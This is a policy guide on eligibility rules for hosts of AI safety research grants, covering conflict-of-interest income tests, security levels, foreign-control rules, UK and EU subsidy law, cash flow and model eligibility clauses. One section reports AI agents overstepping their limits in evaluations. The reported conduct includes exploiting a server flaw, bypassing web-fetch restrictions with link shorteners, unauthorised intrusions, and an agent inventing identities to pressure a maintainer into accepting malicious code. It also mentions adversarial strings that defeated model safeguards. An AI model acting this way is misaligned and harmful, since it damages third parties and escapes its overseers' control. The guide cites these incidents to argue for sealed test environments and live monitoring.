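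The income test needs the most care. It should count computing credits and free access to models at the price other customers pay. Suppose a charity receives £1.5m in cash from independent donors, plus £100,000 in cash and £400,000 in credits from one developer. The developer provides about 6% of the charity's cash income but 25% of its total support, so counting only cash would misclassify the charity. Averaging income over three years would also prevent a single large gift from excluding a host that normally has little to do with the developer.

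For a large organisation, the funder should measure income for both the whole host and the group doing the research. A company might supply less than 1% of a university's income but nearly all of one laboratory's computing. This could happen to any group that comes to rely on Nvidia's pledge. If the company left, the laboratory's researchers would be affected even if the loss made little difference to the university.

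The choice of unit matters for public bodies too. OpenAI's gift is about 21% of the Alignment Project's money, which would put the fund just over the threshold for exclusion from a study of OpenAI's models. The gift is about 9% of AISI's whole budget of roughly $80m a year, which would call for managing the conflict rather than exclusion. A drafter should state which percentage counts before any applicant has a reason to argue for the smaller one.

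## Security and foreign-control requirements

A host with no conflict of interest can still have a dangerous model stolen, or let a model it is testing attack someone else's website. The risk of either depends mostly on what its researchers handle.

| What the researchers handle | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Published theory, or models that anyone can download | Very little, since there is almost nothing to steal |
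| A released model that they use over the internet | Someone hijacks the account, or an AI agent misbehaves online |
| An unreleased model, or one with its safeguards off, that stays on the developer's computers | Someone misuses it or leaks confidential details about it |
| A copy of an unreleased model's weights | A thief gets the model for good |
| Findings that could help an attacker | The wrong people read them |

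Much academic safety research belongs in the first two rows, so a fund that requires a high-security host for every project would spend money protecting papers it wants people to read.

The last row can apply to any project, even one that looked harmless at the start. In 2023 Zou and colleagues, based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, used downloadable models to find strings of text that defeated the models' safeguards. The same strings often worked on commercial chatbots. The team needed no secret material, but it had to recognise that it should warn the companies before publishing.

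### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, 2024) provides the best-known scale for protecting weights. It identifies 38 ways to steal a model and defines five security levels (SLs) by the strongest attacker that each should stop. The budgets below are rough estimates of an attacker's resources.

| Level | Attacker | What the attacker might put into one theft |
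|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal gang or an insider | Ten experts, several months, up to $1m |
| SL4 | A leading state's hackers on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10m |
| SL5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1bn |

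The first two levels mostly require basic security practices, such as strong login checks, prompt software updates and encrypted storage. From SL3 upwards, a host must also protect the weights from its own staff. It keeps the weights on a few closely monitored machines, reduces the number of people who can access them and pays outsiders to try to steal them. The trade publication SecurityWeek noted that RAND's recommendations focus heavily on limiting access.

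The top levels need measures that few organisations could buy in 2024, such as a network with no connection to the outside world and a physical limit on how fast data can leave the building. The limit works because model weights are very large files, so a thief with a slow connection might need months to copy them.

An eligibility rule should name the attackers that matter and the measures the host must have in place, rather than simply require "SL5". The first version of a detailed standard for that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026, and officials have no established certificate to ask for.

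Protecting model weights does not protect the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, some of which can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) extends the approach to these insights and lists 44 ways to steal them. RAND calls the new framework descriptive rather than prescriptive, which is another reason not to turn its levels directly into a pass-or-fail test.

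### How secure are today's hosts?

Developers do not publicly state which level they have reached, so *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives only the speaker's personal estimate.

Anthropic has disclosed more about its security than most. When it strengthened its security in May 2025, it did not aim to stop sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company, which suggests it was below SL4 at the time. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic had decided by April 2026 that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

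Few other hosts could do this, since the 150 engineers are about four times METR's entire staff. But a developer attracts far more capable thieves than a small charity, so its larger security team does not necessarily make it safer.

There is less evidence about universities and start-ups. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. The leak shows the danger of sending copies to many places, because security then depends on the least careful recipient. It does not show that universities in particular were careless, since nobody has publicly identified the leaker.

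### The recorder at OpenAI

A rich company can also have security problems inside its own offices. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who joined the company in July 2025, of hiding it there about two days earlier. They say cameras recorded him near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to attend meetings there.

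In October prosecutors said Alfozan had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) also reports that he had booked a one-way flight there. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

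The claim that Alfozan was a spy now looks weaker. He faces no espionage charge. He has pleaded not guilty to a single count of secretly recording conversations and will go on trial on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). On 24 November a judge granted him bail of $1m. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said (The Jerusalem Post, *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). Prosecutors opposed his release and dispute that their investigation is complete (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*).

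A drafter therefore should not cite the case as an example of foreign espionage. The recorder is still good evidence that wealth and cameras alone do not make a frontier developer's offices secure. OpenAI's staff found the device quickly, but two days of meetings could have revealed a lot because, according to the complaint, executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research.

### When the research does the damage

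Most security rules are about keeping outsiders away from a model. AI agents create the opposite problem, because an agent can leave its test and affect the outside world.

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get past the limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic judged the impact minimal but cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

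Anthropic had already reported more serious incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by one outside partner. The partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration left it connected to the internet.

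AISI, a government institute, had a similar problem. Its *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise that staff ran 122 times in July 2026 with several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer, who refused, to approve the code. AISI found no resulting harm, though in several cases only an alert person had prevented it.

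AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters to find out what the models could do at their most capable. Some tasks were also set up wrongly, so they appeared to the agent to have no permitted solution. The rate of ten runs in 122 is therefore a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. It is much more useful to a funder of safety research, because researchers create such conditions on purpose.

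AISI's report is unlikely to be a publicity stunt, since AISI has no model to sell and had to admit its own mistakes. Some commentators had wondered whether the summer's incidents were staged to show off powerful models, according to the legal news service Out-Law.

### What a host that tests agents needs

These incidents suggest which security measures a funder should ask for. Anthropic already asks for several of them from every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards, so a host without them may lose access to those models even if the funder does not require them.

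- **A sealed test environment.** The agent should have no internet access unless the experiment needs it, and staff should check the settings before each evaluation. Anthropic's partner could have caught its mistake this way.
- **A solvable task with written limits.** AISI had not told its agents what they must not do online. Anthropic advises evaluators to write limits as instructions ("do not access the internet") rather than as claims about the test, which may be wrong.
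- **Live monitoring that can stop a run.** AISI's general security system raised the alarm only after an agent had sent data through an anonymity network. A monitor built for the experiment might have blocked the first bad action.
- **Someone on call.** The behaviour at AISI began on a Saturday, and the alert came the following Tuesday. Once it came, staff stopped all the runs within an hour.
- **Searchable records.** Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and still missed an incident from January, which it found in August.
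- **A plan for telling people.** AISI contacted the code-sharing site GitHub and others whom the agents had affected. A host should also know when it must tell the funder.

Most of these security measures should be conditions of the award, because a new team will not have built them yet. The funder can let the host hire staff and design experiments, but forbid it to run any agent until someone independent has tried to break out of the test environment. For a small host, the cheapest option may be to run its tests on a system that AISI or a larger university already maintains. Even then, the funder should see the results of a recent check, because AISI had a security team and years of experience when its own tests went wrong.

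### Rules on country, ownership and partners

Governments also restrict research based on where an organisation is located, who owns it and whom its researchers work with. The main rules differ a lot in what triggers them.

| Rule | What triggers it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| US, CHIPS and Science Act (2022) | A researcher belongs to a "malign foreign talent recruitment program" tied to a country of concern, such as China, Iran, North Korea or Russia | The researcher cannot work on a federal research award |
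| US, White House guidelines on research security programmes (2024) | A research institution gets more than $50m a year in federal science funding | It must certify that it has a programme covering cybersecurity, foreign travel, staff training and export controls |
| UK, UKRI standard eligibility (2026) | A foreign owner | The organisation cannot have standard eligibility |
| UK, Academic Technology Approval Scheme | A researcher or postgraduate from a non-exempt country plans to work on certain sensitive technologies | The person needs a government certificate before starting |
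| Canada, Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern (2024) | A project aims to advance a listed technology, and one of its researchers is affiliated with, or supported by, a listed foreign organisation | The federal granting agencies will not fund it |
| EU, Horizon Europe regulation, Article 22(5) (2021) | A call concerns the EU's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security | The call may be limited to organisations in certain countries and, exceptionally, closed to those in the EU under foreign control |

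The American threshold of $50m fits AI safety poorly because it depends on how much federal money an institution receives. A large university needs a full security programme even if its AI researchers only prove theorems, while a charity with ten staff and a dangerous model would be exempt. The rule about talent programmes is more precise. It covers schemes that, for example, require a researcher to hide a foreign job or hand over intellectual property, and it does not bar people because of their nationality.

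The UK relies heavily on individual checks, such as the background checks on Alignment Project hosts. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a buyer must notify the government before taking a stake of more than 25% in a company that does certain kinds of AI work, and ministers can block the deal. The Act covers takeovers, so it doesn't settle whether a funder should give a grant to a foreign-owned company. DSIT can act when a host changes owners, which fills part of that gap.

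Canada's policy is the easiest to check, because the government publishes both lists. The list of foreign organisations had about 100 entries when the policy began, mostly in China, with some in Iran and Russia. The policy applies to the people on a project, so the host stays eligible. A researcher can also become eligible by ending a listed affiliation before applying, which is a fairer remedy than the Hungarian universities had.

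It is harder to say which safety projects Canada's policy covers. Its list of technologies includes machine learning, but the policy applies only to research that aims to advance a listed technology, not just use it. A new training method that makes models more honest would probably count, but a survey of how nurses use chatbots would not. It is unclear whether a test of whether an existing model deceives people would count, so a drafter who borrows the policy should add examples to settle such cases.

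The European rule has the most far-reaching ownership test. The Commission's work programmes can exclude an organisation, or admit it only on conditions, if it is based in the EU or an associated country but is "directly or indirectly controlled" from a country outside the scheme. Google DeepMind, for example, is based in London, and the UK has been associated with Horizon Europe since 2024, but its parent company is American. It could enter an ordinary call but be excluded from a restricted one. The regulation reserves this exclusion for "duly justified and exceptional reasons", and the Commission sets the restrictions call by call, so an applicant has to read the work programme as well as the regulation.

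Ownership rules make most sense when the funder wants to keep a technology under its own country's control. They do much less to prevent theft. OpenAI, for example, is an American company and would pass an American ownership test even if someone were secretly recording its meetings. Ownership rules also work badly for charities, which have no owners. A funder can instead ask about a charity's ties to foreign governments, using the same questions about income, board seats and publication that it asks about ties to AI developers.

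### What strict rules cost

AI research depends on people who move between countries. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022 researchers with first degrees from China made up 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions, slightly more than those with American first degrees. A rule against Chinese nationals would exclude many of the people best able to do the work. Restrictions based on current employers and funders would exclude far fewer, and would more directly address the concern that someone has an obligation to a foreign state.

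Even a narrow rule can deter applicants if they cannot tell whether it covers them. A researcher who once gave a paid lecture in Beijing may decide not to risk applying. Funders would help by publishing the list of organisations, as Canada does, and answering questions before the deadline.

Secrecy also means fewer people can find mistakes. Anthropic's own search missed the January incident, which it found only while collecting transcripts to share with METR. A host that shares no records with outsiders loses such accidental checks as well as the planned ones. A security rule should therefore specify who outside the host can see restricted work, and restrict only the details that need protection. AISI published a detailed account of its incident while working with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind.

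Small hosts would feel the expense most. Suppose a charity needs two security specialists for a one-year project, at £100,000 each including overheads. They would use up £200,000 of an average Alignment Project grant of £450,000. A university can spread that cost over many projects. A funder that demands this level of protection without paying for it will mostly get large hosts, some of them companies with a stake in the results.

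### One bar or several levels

A single security standard is easy to announce and check, and applicants cannot avoid it by making their project sound harmless. It suits a programme in which all the work is equally sensitive, as was nearly the case in ARIA's search for one host to hold a powerful model. In a fund with dozens of different projects, a single standard will be too strict for theoretical work or too weak for projects that hold model weights.

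Requirements that rise with the sensitivity of the project avoid this. A reasonable version would look like this:

| Project | Security before the work starts | Checks on people and ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, and experiments on downloadable models that take no actions online | Ordinary good practice | Normal due diligence |
| Tests of AI agents | An environment that someone has tried to break out of, live monitoring and a person on call | Normal due diligence |
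| Work with unreleased models on the developer's computers, or on findings that could help an attacker | Named users, access logs and a review before publication, plus the measures for agents if the project uses them | Other jobs and funding of everyone with access |
| Work with copies of an unreleased model's weights | Outside inspection, with protection against criminal gangs and insiders (SL3) as a minimum | Owners, board and main funders, with the funder's consent to any change |

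SL3 would not be enough for weights that a foreign state badly wants. Hardly any university, charity or start-up could protect such weights, and a longer application form would not change this. Research on them should take place on the developer's own premises, or in a state laboratory whose staff have clearances.

Applicants have a reason to understate how sensitive their work is, so the funder, rather than the applicant, should assign the sensitivity level. This requires an official who understands the experiment. A small funder could borrow such an official from AISI or a similar institute.

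Projects also change after the grant begins. Suppose that eight months into a grant for theory, a developer offers to let the team try its method on an unreleased model. The grant agreement should require the team to tell the funder before accepting, and the funder should be ready to pay for the extra security or arrange for the experiment to run at the developer's offices. The team can continue the theory work while the funder makes its checks.

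## How subsidy and cost rules limit who can take the money

A start-up with no conflict of interest and excellent security may still be unable to accept a government grant, because the law limits public support for organisations that sell things. A charity may not face those limits but may lack the cash to work for months before the funder pays. The list of who may apply seldom covers either problem.

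### Who counts as an enterprise

Under the UK's *Subsidy Control Act 2022*, public support is a subsidy if it gives some enterprises an economic advantage over others and could affect competition, investment or trade. An enterprise is anyone who offers goods or services on a market, whatever their legal form. The Scottish Government tells public bodies to ask whether a private operator could, in principle, do the same work for profit.

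The Act treats an organisation as an enterprise only "to the extent" that it engages in economic activity, so a university or charity can be an enterprise for one project and not for another. University teaching and research rarely count as economic activity, according to the law firm Hill Dickinson's *Universities and Subsidy Control* (2024). Charities can qualify as enterprises more easily. The government's guide for recipients, *Subsidy Control*, gives the example of a charity that charges for training courses. A charity that sells safety tests to AI developers also qualifies, since companies such as Apollo Research sell them too.

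| Host and project | Would a grant be a subsidy? |
|---|---|
| A university develops a theory of alignment and publishes it | No |
| A university laboratory improves a testing service that it sells | Probably |
| A charity that sells tests does a separate study and publishes it free | Probably not, if none of the money supports the tests it sells |
| The same charity improves the tests it sells | Probably |
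| A start-up develops a product for monitoring AI agents | Yes, unless the terms are no better than the market would offer |

AISI told Alignment Project applicants that the subsidy limit generally does not apply to academic institutions and non-profits. This is a fair summary for most of them, but it could mislead the testing charity. Funders should ask on the application form what the grant will pay for and whether the host will sell the result.

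The law is unsettled on whether a charity that trades for a good cause is an enterprise. Under the Act, an activity is not economic if its purpose is not economic. In *Peters v Haringey*, discussed in Local Government Lawyer, the court found that a council's transaction was not commercial because the council's motive was not commercial, even if the transaction made a profit. By the same reasoning, a charity that sells tests only to make AI safer might not be an enterprise. But a council's main business is not economic, and it is unclear how courts would treat an organisation that depends on income from sales. A cautious funder should assume that paid testing is economic, because a tribunal can order a host to repay an unlawful subsidy.

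### The £315,000 limit

Minimal financial assistance (MFA) lets a public body give an enterprise a small subsidy without the usual legal assessment. An enterprise can receive up to £315,000 in MFA over two to three years.

AISI's guidance described this as a test of past receipts: an enterprise must not have received more than £315,000 in the last three fiscal years. The *Subsidy Control Act 2022* is stricter because it also counts the new award. Before giving the money, the public body must state the amount and get the enterprise's written confirmation that the award will not take its total over the limit.

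A start-up that has already received £250,000 in MFA and asks for another £90,000 would pass AISI's test as written, because £250,000 is below the limit. It would fail under the Act, because the award would bring its total to £340,000, which is £25,000 over the limit. It could receive at most £65,000 more as MFA.

The difference is even larger for a company that has never had a subsidy. From AISI's wording, it might expect to be able to ask for the project's usual maximum of £1m. It can receive only £315,000 as MFA, which is 70% of the project's average grant.

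The period covers the current financial year so far and the two financial years before it. Each year ends on 31 March. If the start-up received £150,000 of its MFA in June 2024 and the other £100,000 in November 2025, and signs the new agreement on 15 March 2027, both earlier awards count and the total is £340,000. If it signs on 1 April instead, the 2024 award no longer counts and the total is £190,000. The signing date is usually the one that counts, because the Act treats a subsidy as given once the enterprise has an enforceable right to it. Spreading the payments over several years therefore does not help, but the funder may be able to save the project by waiting two weeks to sign.

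Applicants can easily get the total wrong in other ways:

- **Other subsidies.** Only MFA, a similar category for public services such as rural buses, and some older small awards count towards the total. A start-up that received £400,000 by another legal route may still have its whole allowance.
- **Support in kind.** Free equipment or computing counts at its cash value.
- **Related companies.** Enterprises under common control share one limit. Control includes the power to influence a company's policy materially, even without a majority of the shares. If an affiliated non-profit sells services, it may have to share its £315,000 with the AI company behind it.
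- **Takeovers.** A company that buys another enterprise also takes on its record of MFA.

Donations from companies can also count towards the limit, because the Act treats private money as public if a public body in substance decides who gets it. The Alignment Project's computing credits from Amazon Web Services could therefore count towards a start-up's total if AISI chose the recipients.

An official can check some of this in the government's public subsidy database, but MFA awards of £100,000 or less do not have to appear there. Three awards of £100,000 could nearly exhaust the limit without being listed, so the funder has to rely on the applicant's own records, which the applicant must keep for at least three years.

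### Larger sums for companies

The £315,000 limit applies only to the shortcut. A government can lawfully give a company much more through the alternatives, which the law firm CMS lists as "streamlined routes", subsidy schemes and a full assessment of a single subsidy.

A streamlined route is a set of subsidy terms that the government has already approved, so a funder that follows them does not need its own assessment. The research route covers feasibility studies, industrial research and experimental development, and some support for smaller firms. It caps both the subsidy and its share of the project's costs. The government's *Research, Development and Innovation Streamlined Route Guidance* gives the example of a £1.2m project, which could receive £600,000 under a £1m cap and a 50% share. The company must fund the rest, and normally cannot start work before the funder has committed the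 money. This suits a start-up with investors and a product to build, but not one that wants to work on mathematical theory.

For other projects, a funder can assess the subsidy against seven principles in the Act. Broadly, the subsidy must serve a defined policy aim, change what the recipient does and be no larger than necessary. It must also avoid needless harm to competition, and its benefits must outweigh its harms. The requirement to change what the recipient does is a legal version of the additionality test. A small safety company could meet it by showing that it cannot afford the project, but a frontier developer would find that hard to show.

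The assessment need not be burdensome for grants of this size. Officials should keep it in proportion to the risk to competition. Generally, only subsidies of £25m or more need a report from the Subsidy Advice Unit, part of the competition regulator. The threshold was £10m until 2025, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *UK subsidy control regime*.

A fund that expects to support many companies can assess one subsidy scheme in advance and make every award under it. This also protects the hosts, because a rival normally has a month to challenge a single subsidy before the Competition Appeal Tribunal, but can challenge an award made under a scheme there only by arguing that the award did not qualify. AISI's answers to applicants mentioned only Minimal Financial Assistance (MFA). A new fund that wants companies to lead projects of £450,000 should set up a scheme before it opens.

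Funders can also buy the research. A purchase gives the seller no subsidy if the terms are no better than the market would offer, and a competitive tender is a good way to show this. ARIA pays its red team through a service contract. Contracts work well for a defined job, such as testing a model for specified abilities, but badly for open-ended research, because the buyer has to describe the work in advance.

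For the same reason, an investment on market terms is not a subsidy. An investment that private investors choose and pay for themselves is not a subsidy either, which may be partly why AISI offered companies venture capital.

### The share of costs that EU governments may pay

EU governments must normally notify the European Commission of planned state aid and wait for its approval. The General Block Exemption Regulation lets them skip this step for certain kinds of aid, including research grants, if they follow its terms. Like the UK rules, it applies to economic activity, so a university's independent research usually falls outside it.

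The regulation limits the share of a project's eligible costs that a government may pay. The basic limits in Article 25 of the current version depend on how close the work is to a product and how big the company is:

| Kind of research | Example in AI safety | Large company | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental research | A proof about how training shapes a model's goals | 100% | 100% | 100% |
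| Industrial research | A new way to detect deception, tested in a laboratory | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Experimental development | A working prototype of a deception detector for customers | 25% | 35% | 45% |

A company can get another 15 percentage points for industrial research or experimental development if it collaborates in certain ways or publishes its results widely, up to a total of 80%. For a small company that publishes, the limits are 80% for industrial research and 60% for experimental development. If it spends €600,000 on a prototype, the government can pay €360,000 and the company has to cover the remaining €240,000.

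These limits favour companies with their own money just when research becomes useful to others. They also give applicants a reason to describe a prototype as laboratory research. A funder should have someone who understands the experiment decide its category.

The current regulation expires at the end of 2026. The Commission plans to adopt its replacement in time for 1 January 2027, but on 28 October universities were still asking for changes, including more support for spin-offs (The Guild's *Universities call for smarter State aid rules to strengthen Europe’s innovation capacity* (2026)). According to Lexxion's *The Draft New GBER*, the draft adds a category of "applied research" that combines industrial research and experimental development, which would remove some of the arguments over classification. The draft also allows a higher share for small amounts of aid, so anyone drafting a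 call for 2027 should check the final percentages.

The draft could also help safety start-ups, because it would let some start-ups classed as "in difficulty" receive research aid. The current rules exclude companies in difficulty from most aid, and a start-up that has spent much of its capital on research often meets that definition even if its investors are content.

### The cash a host needs

A host that meets the subsidy rules still has to pay its staff before the grant arrives, because AISI pays monthly in arrears, subject to milestone reports. If a £600,000 grant is spent evenly over twelve months and each payment arrives six weeks after the month ends, the host has to cover £125,000 itself before the first payment.

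The shortfall then persists. Each £50,000 payment reduces it to £75,000, and over the next month it climbs back to £125,000. The host gets its last payment about six weeks after the project ends. For even spending, the largest sum it has to advance is:

monthly spending × (1 + months between the end of a claim month and payment)

Small changes in the terms make a large difference:

| Terms for a £600,000, twelve-month grant | Most cash the host must advance |
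|---|---|
| Monthly claims, paid after six weeks | £125,000 |
| Monthly claims, with a further month's delay over a missing report | £175,000 |
| Quarterly claims, paid after six weeks | £225,000 |
| Monthly claims paid after six weeks, with the grant covering 80% of a £750,000 project | About £269,000, of which £150,000 never comes back |

A university with an income of hundreds of millions can easily cover £125,000. A charity with reserves of £150,000 could host only one such grant. Borrowing the money at 10% would cost it roughly £10,000 in interest over the year, and many new charities could not get a loan. A host without reserves may also fail AISI's financial checks.

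AISI rarely pays in advance and decides each case individually, so a small charity may have to write a full application before it learns whether it can afford to accept the grant. A better rule would offer every host below a stated size an advance of about two and a half months' spending, and deduct it from the final claims. If ten small hosts each received £125,000, the government would have £1.25m at risk, less than 5% of the Alignment Project's £27m, and would lose the full £1.25m only if all ten failed.

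A small team can also ask a university to host the grant and pay the team as a collaborator. The university then advances the cash, if it agrees to pay the team promptly. But the team gives up control of the grant, which is a serious drawback if its independence was the reason for funding it.

### Overheads and outside money

AISI pays 100% of eligible costs, whereas UK research councils have traditionally paid 80% of a project's full cost and left the university to find the rest. Universities can often cover the gap from other income, such as fees from overseas students. A research charity may find this harder, because it has no students and may have only one or two donors.

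A grant that covers 100% of eligible costs can still fall short of the project's full cost. AISI covers rent, utilities, shared computer systems and administrative staff only as far as they directly support the project. It does not pay for training, or for equipment that will mostly be useful after the project ends. Suppose a new charity needs £40,000 of secure servers that will last five years and £20,000 of security training. On top of the £125,000 it advances, the charity would have to raise £60,000 that AISI would not repay, whereas a university may already have the servers and trained staff.

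A flat cap on overheads has a similar effect. If a charity has direct costs of £500,000 and overheads of £150,000, a cap of 15% of direct costs would cover only half the overheads. The charity could cut its finance staff to cover the rest, but the funder relies on those people to account for the grant. Checking a small host's actual overheads and then paying them is usually a better use of money than imposing a cap that may leave the grant without proper records.

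Some funders also require a host to bring money from elsewhere, as ARIA did with its 20% requirement. This can push an independent charity towards donors with ties to AI developers. AISI allows outside funding but doesn't require it, and asks applicants to declare it. A compulsory contribution is easier to justify when the host is a company that expects to profit from the results. A funder that wants a host with no ties to the industry should be ready to pay the whole cost.

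## Drafting the rule and trying it on applicants

In this section's invented example, a British government department has £20m to spend on AI safety research over three years: £4m for small grants in open theory, £4m for testing companies' models, and £12m for one institute that will hold copies of unreleased models' weights. A single eligibility rule would work badly for all three. If it were strict enough for the institute, it would exclude most mathematicians. If it were loose enough to admit them, it could let one developer control another's weights.

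The drafter starts by ranking the four demands on a host, to settle in advance which should give way when they conflict.

| Strand | Most important | Next | Next | Least important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open theory, £4m | Access to talent | Accountability | Independence | Security |
| Model testing, £4m | Independence | Access to models | Security | Accountability |
| Institute, £12m | Security | Independence | Access to models | Accountability |

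Accountability comes last in two strands only because the department's standard agreement provides most of it, whoever the host is.

The clauses share two definitions. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models using more computing power than a threshold the department publishes, together with every organisation it controls. One organisation controls another if it can appoint or remove most of the other's board, holds most of its votes, or can veto its major decisions.

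### The clause for open theory

> Any organisation in any country may host a theory grant if it has its own legal identity and is not a frontier developer. The host must employ the lead researcher and publish the results free of charge. It may not use the grant to support anything it sells.

The clause is broad because good theorists work in many kinds of organisation and their work involves little that needs protecting from theft. ARIA took a similar view when it invited individuals, universities, companies of any size, charities and public research organisations to apply for theory projects in Safeguarded AI.

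The department keeps each grant just under £100,000, which gives it about 40 grants and much less paperwork. For low-risk grants below that sum, the UK government's *Risk, Controls and Assurance* guidance requires only basic checks, such as those on identity, accounts, ownership and conflicts of interest. If the organisation or one of its directors is foreign, officials should also check them against sanctions lists. The government recommends a short version of its model agreement for grants of this size.

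The clause stops frontier developers from hosting, even though they employ some of the best alignment theorists. But a developer can easily fund that work itself, and its staff can still join a project without pay.

### The clause for testing models

> Any organisation with its own legal identity may host a testing grant if no company with a stake in the results controls it, supplies more than 20% of its income (not counting this grant) or can block its findings. A company has a stake if the project tests its model or a direct competitor's. Anyone who works for such a company, or directly owns its shares, may advise the project but may not choose the tests or analyse the results. These limits also apply to everyone the host pays from the grant.

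This is a shortened version of the five-part independence test. It counts competitors because a developer can gain from a bad report on a rival as well as from a good report on itself. The clause admits companies, so before opening the strand, the department sets up a subsidy scheme that allows grants of £400,000.

The 20% limit could exclude the people who know most about testing, because they learned it by working for developers. This is a serious drawback, though some of them would still qualify because the limit applies to each developer separately. A tester that earns 60% of its income from one developer would fail, but one that earns 15% from each of five would pass. The second tester could survive losing any one customer, but it still gets 75% of its income from the industry. Applicants should therefore report the combined figure, and reviewers should weigh it.

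### The clause for the institute

> The host must be a UK-based university, non-profit or public body with its own legal identity. No AI developer may appoint anyone to the host's board or supply more than 20% of the host's income (not counting this grant). Nobody who works for a developer may have access to the weights.

Independence matters for practical as well as scientific reasons. A developer is unlikely to lend an unreleased model to an institute if a competitor's employee sits on the board. Barring companies also prevents owners from selling the institute, and everything it has learned, to the highest bidder.

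The security test belongs in the agreement, because few applicants will already have a suitable building. The department would first release perhaps £2m for staff and construction. It would release the remaining £10m only after an outside inspector has confirmed that the host can protect model weights against criminal gangs and insiders, the minimum under tiered security, and after at least one developer has agreed in writing to lend a model.

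The best argument against the clause is that it excludes the organisations with the most practice at protecting weights. The department could answer that developers can already study their own weights, and that this institute exists to let others study them. Models that a hostile state badly wants should stay on the developer's premises, where researchers can study them on a testing grant.

The department also needs a plan for when the £12m award ends. The Cabinet Office's *Model Grant Funding Agreement* (2025), the template that departments adapt for their own grants, lets a funder demand an exit plan within three months of signing. Under the template, the host owns the intellectual property in what it produces, but the government owns assets that the host buys or improves with the grant until the government agrees otherwise. Model weights that the institute trains itself could fall into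 either category, so the department should name their owner and say where they go if the institute closes.

### Five applicants

| Applicant | Open theory | Model testing | Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| University group whose lead works one day a week for a developer | Eligible | Eligible, if someone else chooses the tests and analyses the results | Eligible, if the lead gives up the job or has no access to weights |
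| Start-up already at its subsidy limit | Eligible, if the work is separate from what it sells | Eligible, through the subsidy scheme | Not eligible |
| Non-profit that gets 60% of its income and two of its seven board members from a developer | Eligible | Not eligible if the developer has a stake | Not eligible |
| National laboratory | Eligible | Eligible, if its department cannot block the findings | Eligible |
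| Researcher with no employer | Not eligible | Not eligible | Not eligible |

**The university group.** The university passes every clause because the developer pays the lead, not the institution, so the testing clause needs a sentence about people. Suppose the lead earns £70,000 from the university and another £70,000 for her day at the developer. Half her pay would come from a company with a stake in the results, and the university's accounts would not show it. She may feel punished for knowing the models well, but she can still advise on how they work, and the university can put a colleague in charge of the tests without anyone's permission.

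**The start-up.** This company has used up its £315,000 of minimal financial assistance, so it can take a theory grant only if the grant is not a subsidy. The *Model Grant Funding Agreement* has optional wording for this, under which the host accepts that the funded work is and will remain non-economic and must prevent the grant from cross-subsidising its business. A start-up that sells monitoring software could sign this for a proof about how training shapes a model's goals, but could hardly sign it for a theory of monitoring. The institute clause excludes the start-up however good its security is. It could found a separate non-profit to apply, if that non-profit itself meets the clause.

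**The non-profit.** The developer's two directors need two allies to win a vote on the board of seven, so this applicant is excluded from testing because of its funding, not its board seats. If the non-profit has an income of £1m, £600,000 of it comes from the developer. To reduce that share to 20% while keeping all the developer's money, the non-profit would need £2.4m from other sources, six times what it gets from them now. It could instead cut the developer's contribution to £100,000, but it would lose half its income.

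The result may be unfair, because the non-profit might have a long record of publishing criticism of its donor. But an official cannot easily tell which criticisms it decided not to publish. The exclusion covers only projects in which the developer has a stake, so the non-profit could still host others.

This applicant also shows why the clauses leave the grant out of the calculation. If the institute award of £4m a year counted as income, the developer's share would fall from 60% to 12%, and the non-profit would pass the income test by winning the grant it was applying for. The non-profit would depend on the developer again once the grant ended.

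**The national laboratory** has its own legal identity and answers to a different department from the one running the fund. It is probably the strongest candidate for the institute, since it may already have secure buildings and cleared staff. Political control is a greater worry in the testing strand, where a minister could want to suppress an embarrassing result. The laboratory's department must therefore agree in writing not to block findings, except for specified details that are secret or dangerous.

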